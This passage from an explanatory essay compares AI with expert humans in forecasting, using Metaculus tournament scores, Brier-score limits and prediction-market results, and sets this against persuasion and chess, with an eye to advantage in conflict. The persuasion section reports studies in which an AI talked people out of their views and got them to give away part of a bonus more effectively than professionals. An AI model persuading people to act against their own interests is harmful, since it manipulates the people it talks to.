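100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

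so a negative score means that the bots did worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages since 2024. The last column shows what each would mean on a question where the professionals gave the correct answer a 50% chance.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
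| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The last two differences are far too small to show which side was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains why AI caught up. De Neufville is a skilled human forecaster who also works with an AI forecasting company. He thinks that AI's judgement is generally worse than a person's, but that judgement matters less than he used to believe. People often rely on it because proper research would take too long, whereas an AI can do a week's worth of his research in half an hour. As in persuasion, AI's main advantage seems to be the amount it can do in the time available.

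AI forecasters are weaker at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. These are some of the most important questions in a conflict, because anyone choosing between plans has to answer them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the models did significantly worse on them about a year earlier. Experts told Alexander that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions in November 2026. Human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September.

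### How much room is left above the best humans

Equal scores could mean that AI is passing the human level on its way up, or that both are close to the limit of what anyone can predict. The Brier score helps to show why it is hard to tell. If an event has a true probability p given all the available information, and someone forecasts f, the expected score is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second part is the irreducible error. If p is 30%, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and one who answers 40% scores 0.22. The second forecaster is wrong by ten percentage points but does only slightly worse, so it takes many questions to tell the two apart.

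The best evidence that forecasting accuracy has a nearby limit is an older study by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and others, which Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses. The study found that prediction markets were only 3–6% more accurate than simple statistical models at predicting sports results and cinema takings. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replies that sports leagues keep their games unpredictable by making the teams as equal as possible. Metaculus's professional forecasters improve on simple base rates by 0.13 Brier points, compared with about 0.04 for the markets in the sports study. Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the top human forecasters at about 70%.

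Prediction markets offer further evidence, since their prices combine the opinions of many people with money at stake. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had clearly beaten the market prices they were given with the questions. But *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater's AI lab, found that combining its system's forecasts with market prices did better than the prices alone. The prices therefore didn't reflect everything that could be predicted, so they were not quite at the limit.

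Alexander also made three rough estimates of how good a forecaster could possibly be. If a market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, he estimates that the best possible AI would give it 54%, 56% or 62% on average. The highest figure assumes that top human forecasters are as far from perfect as top human chess players, who he estimates are about three pawns short of perfect play. Three pawns may be too low for fast chess, given Leela's results at rook odds. An improvement of 12 percentage points would be valuable to an investor or a general, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

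### The size of the advantage, compared with chess

Putting these results on the same scale as chess takes some liberties, but it gives an idea of the difference. The best engines have ratings more than 700 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, which corresponds to an expected score of about 98%. In persuasion, we can count a conversation as a win if someone who opposed a policy ends up supporting it. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI won 48% of these conversations, and the various groups of humans won between 24% and 34%. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 100 to 190 points. (Some people would have changed their answers anyway, so the true lead may be larger.)

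| Activity | AI's advantage over expert humans | Main source of the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | More than 700 rating points | Better moves |
| Open persuasion by text | About 100 to 190 points | More claims in the same time |
| Forecasting | None that Metaculus could detect | Faster research, offset by weaker judgement |

The war cases can't go in the table because they involved no AI, but they suggest how large an advantage a smaller force would need. Under the square law, a lead like the one in persuasion would fall far short of making up for being outnumbered three to one, even if it carried over to fighting.

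Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has so far been right about forecasting but has done worse for persuasion. The AI was more than three times as good as professionals at getting people to give away part of a bonus, which is a mild case of acting against one's own financial interest. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people who give a few pence to a children's charity aren't really acting against their interests. They could also point out that the AI was no better than the debaters at human speed, though nothing would hold it to that speed outside an experiment. They had argued that speed matters in few real tasks, and text-based persuasion appears to be one of them.

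Small advantages can also add up when an AI uses them many times, as they do in poker. The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This result is unusually good, and luck may have played a part. Alexander attributes it to an AI's ability to bet on hundreds of small markets a week, while a person needs hours to find and study each one. The founder did not expect to repeat it, because his system had already taken most of the easy money and others were now competing for the rest.

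AI could therefore gain from forecasting even if it never became more accurate than the best humans. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas an AI forecast that Alexander bought took five minutes and cost $8. In a conflict, a side with AI forecasters could get an expert-level forecast for every small decision, while a side that relied on people would have to save its experts for the few decisions that seemed most important.
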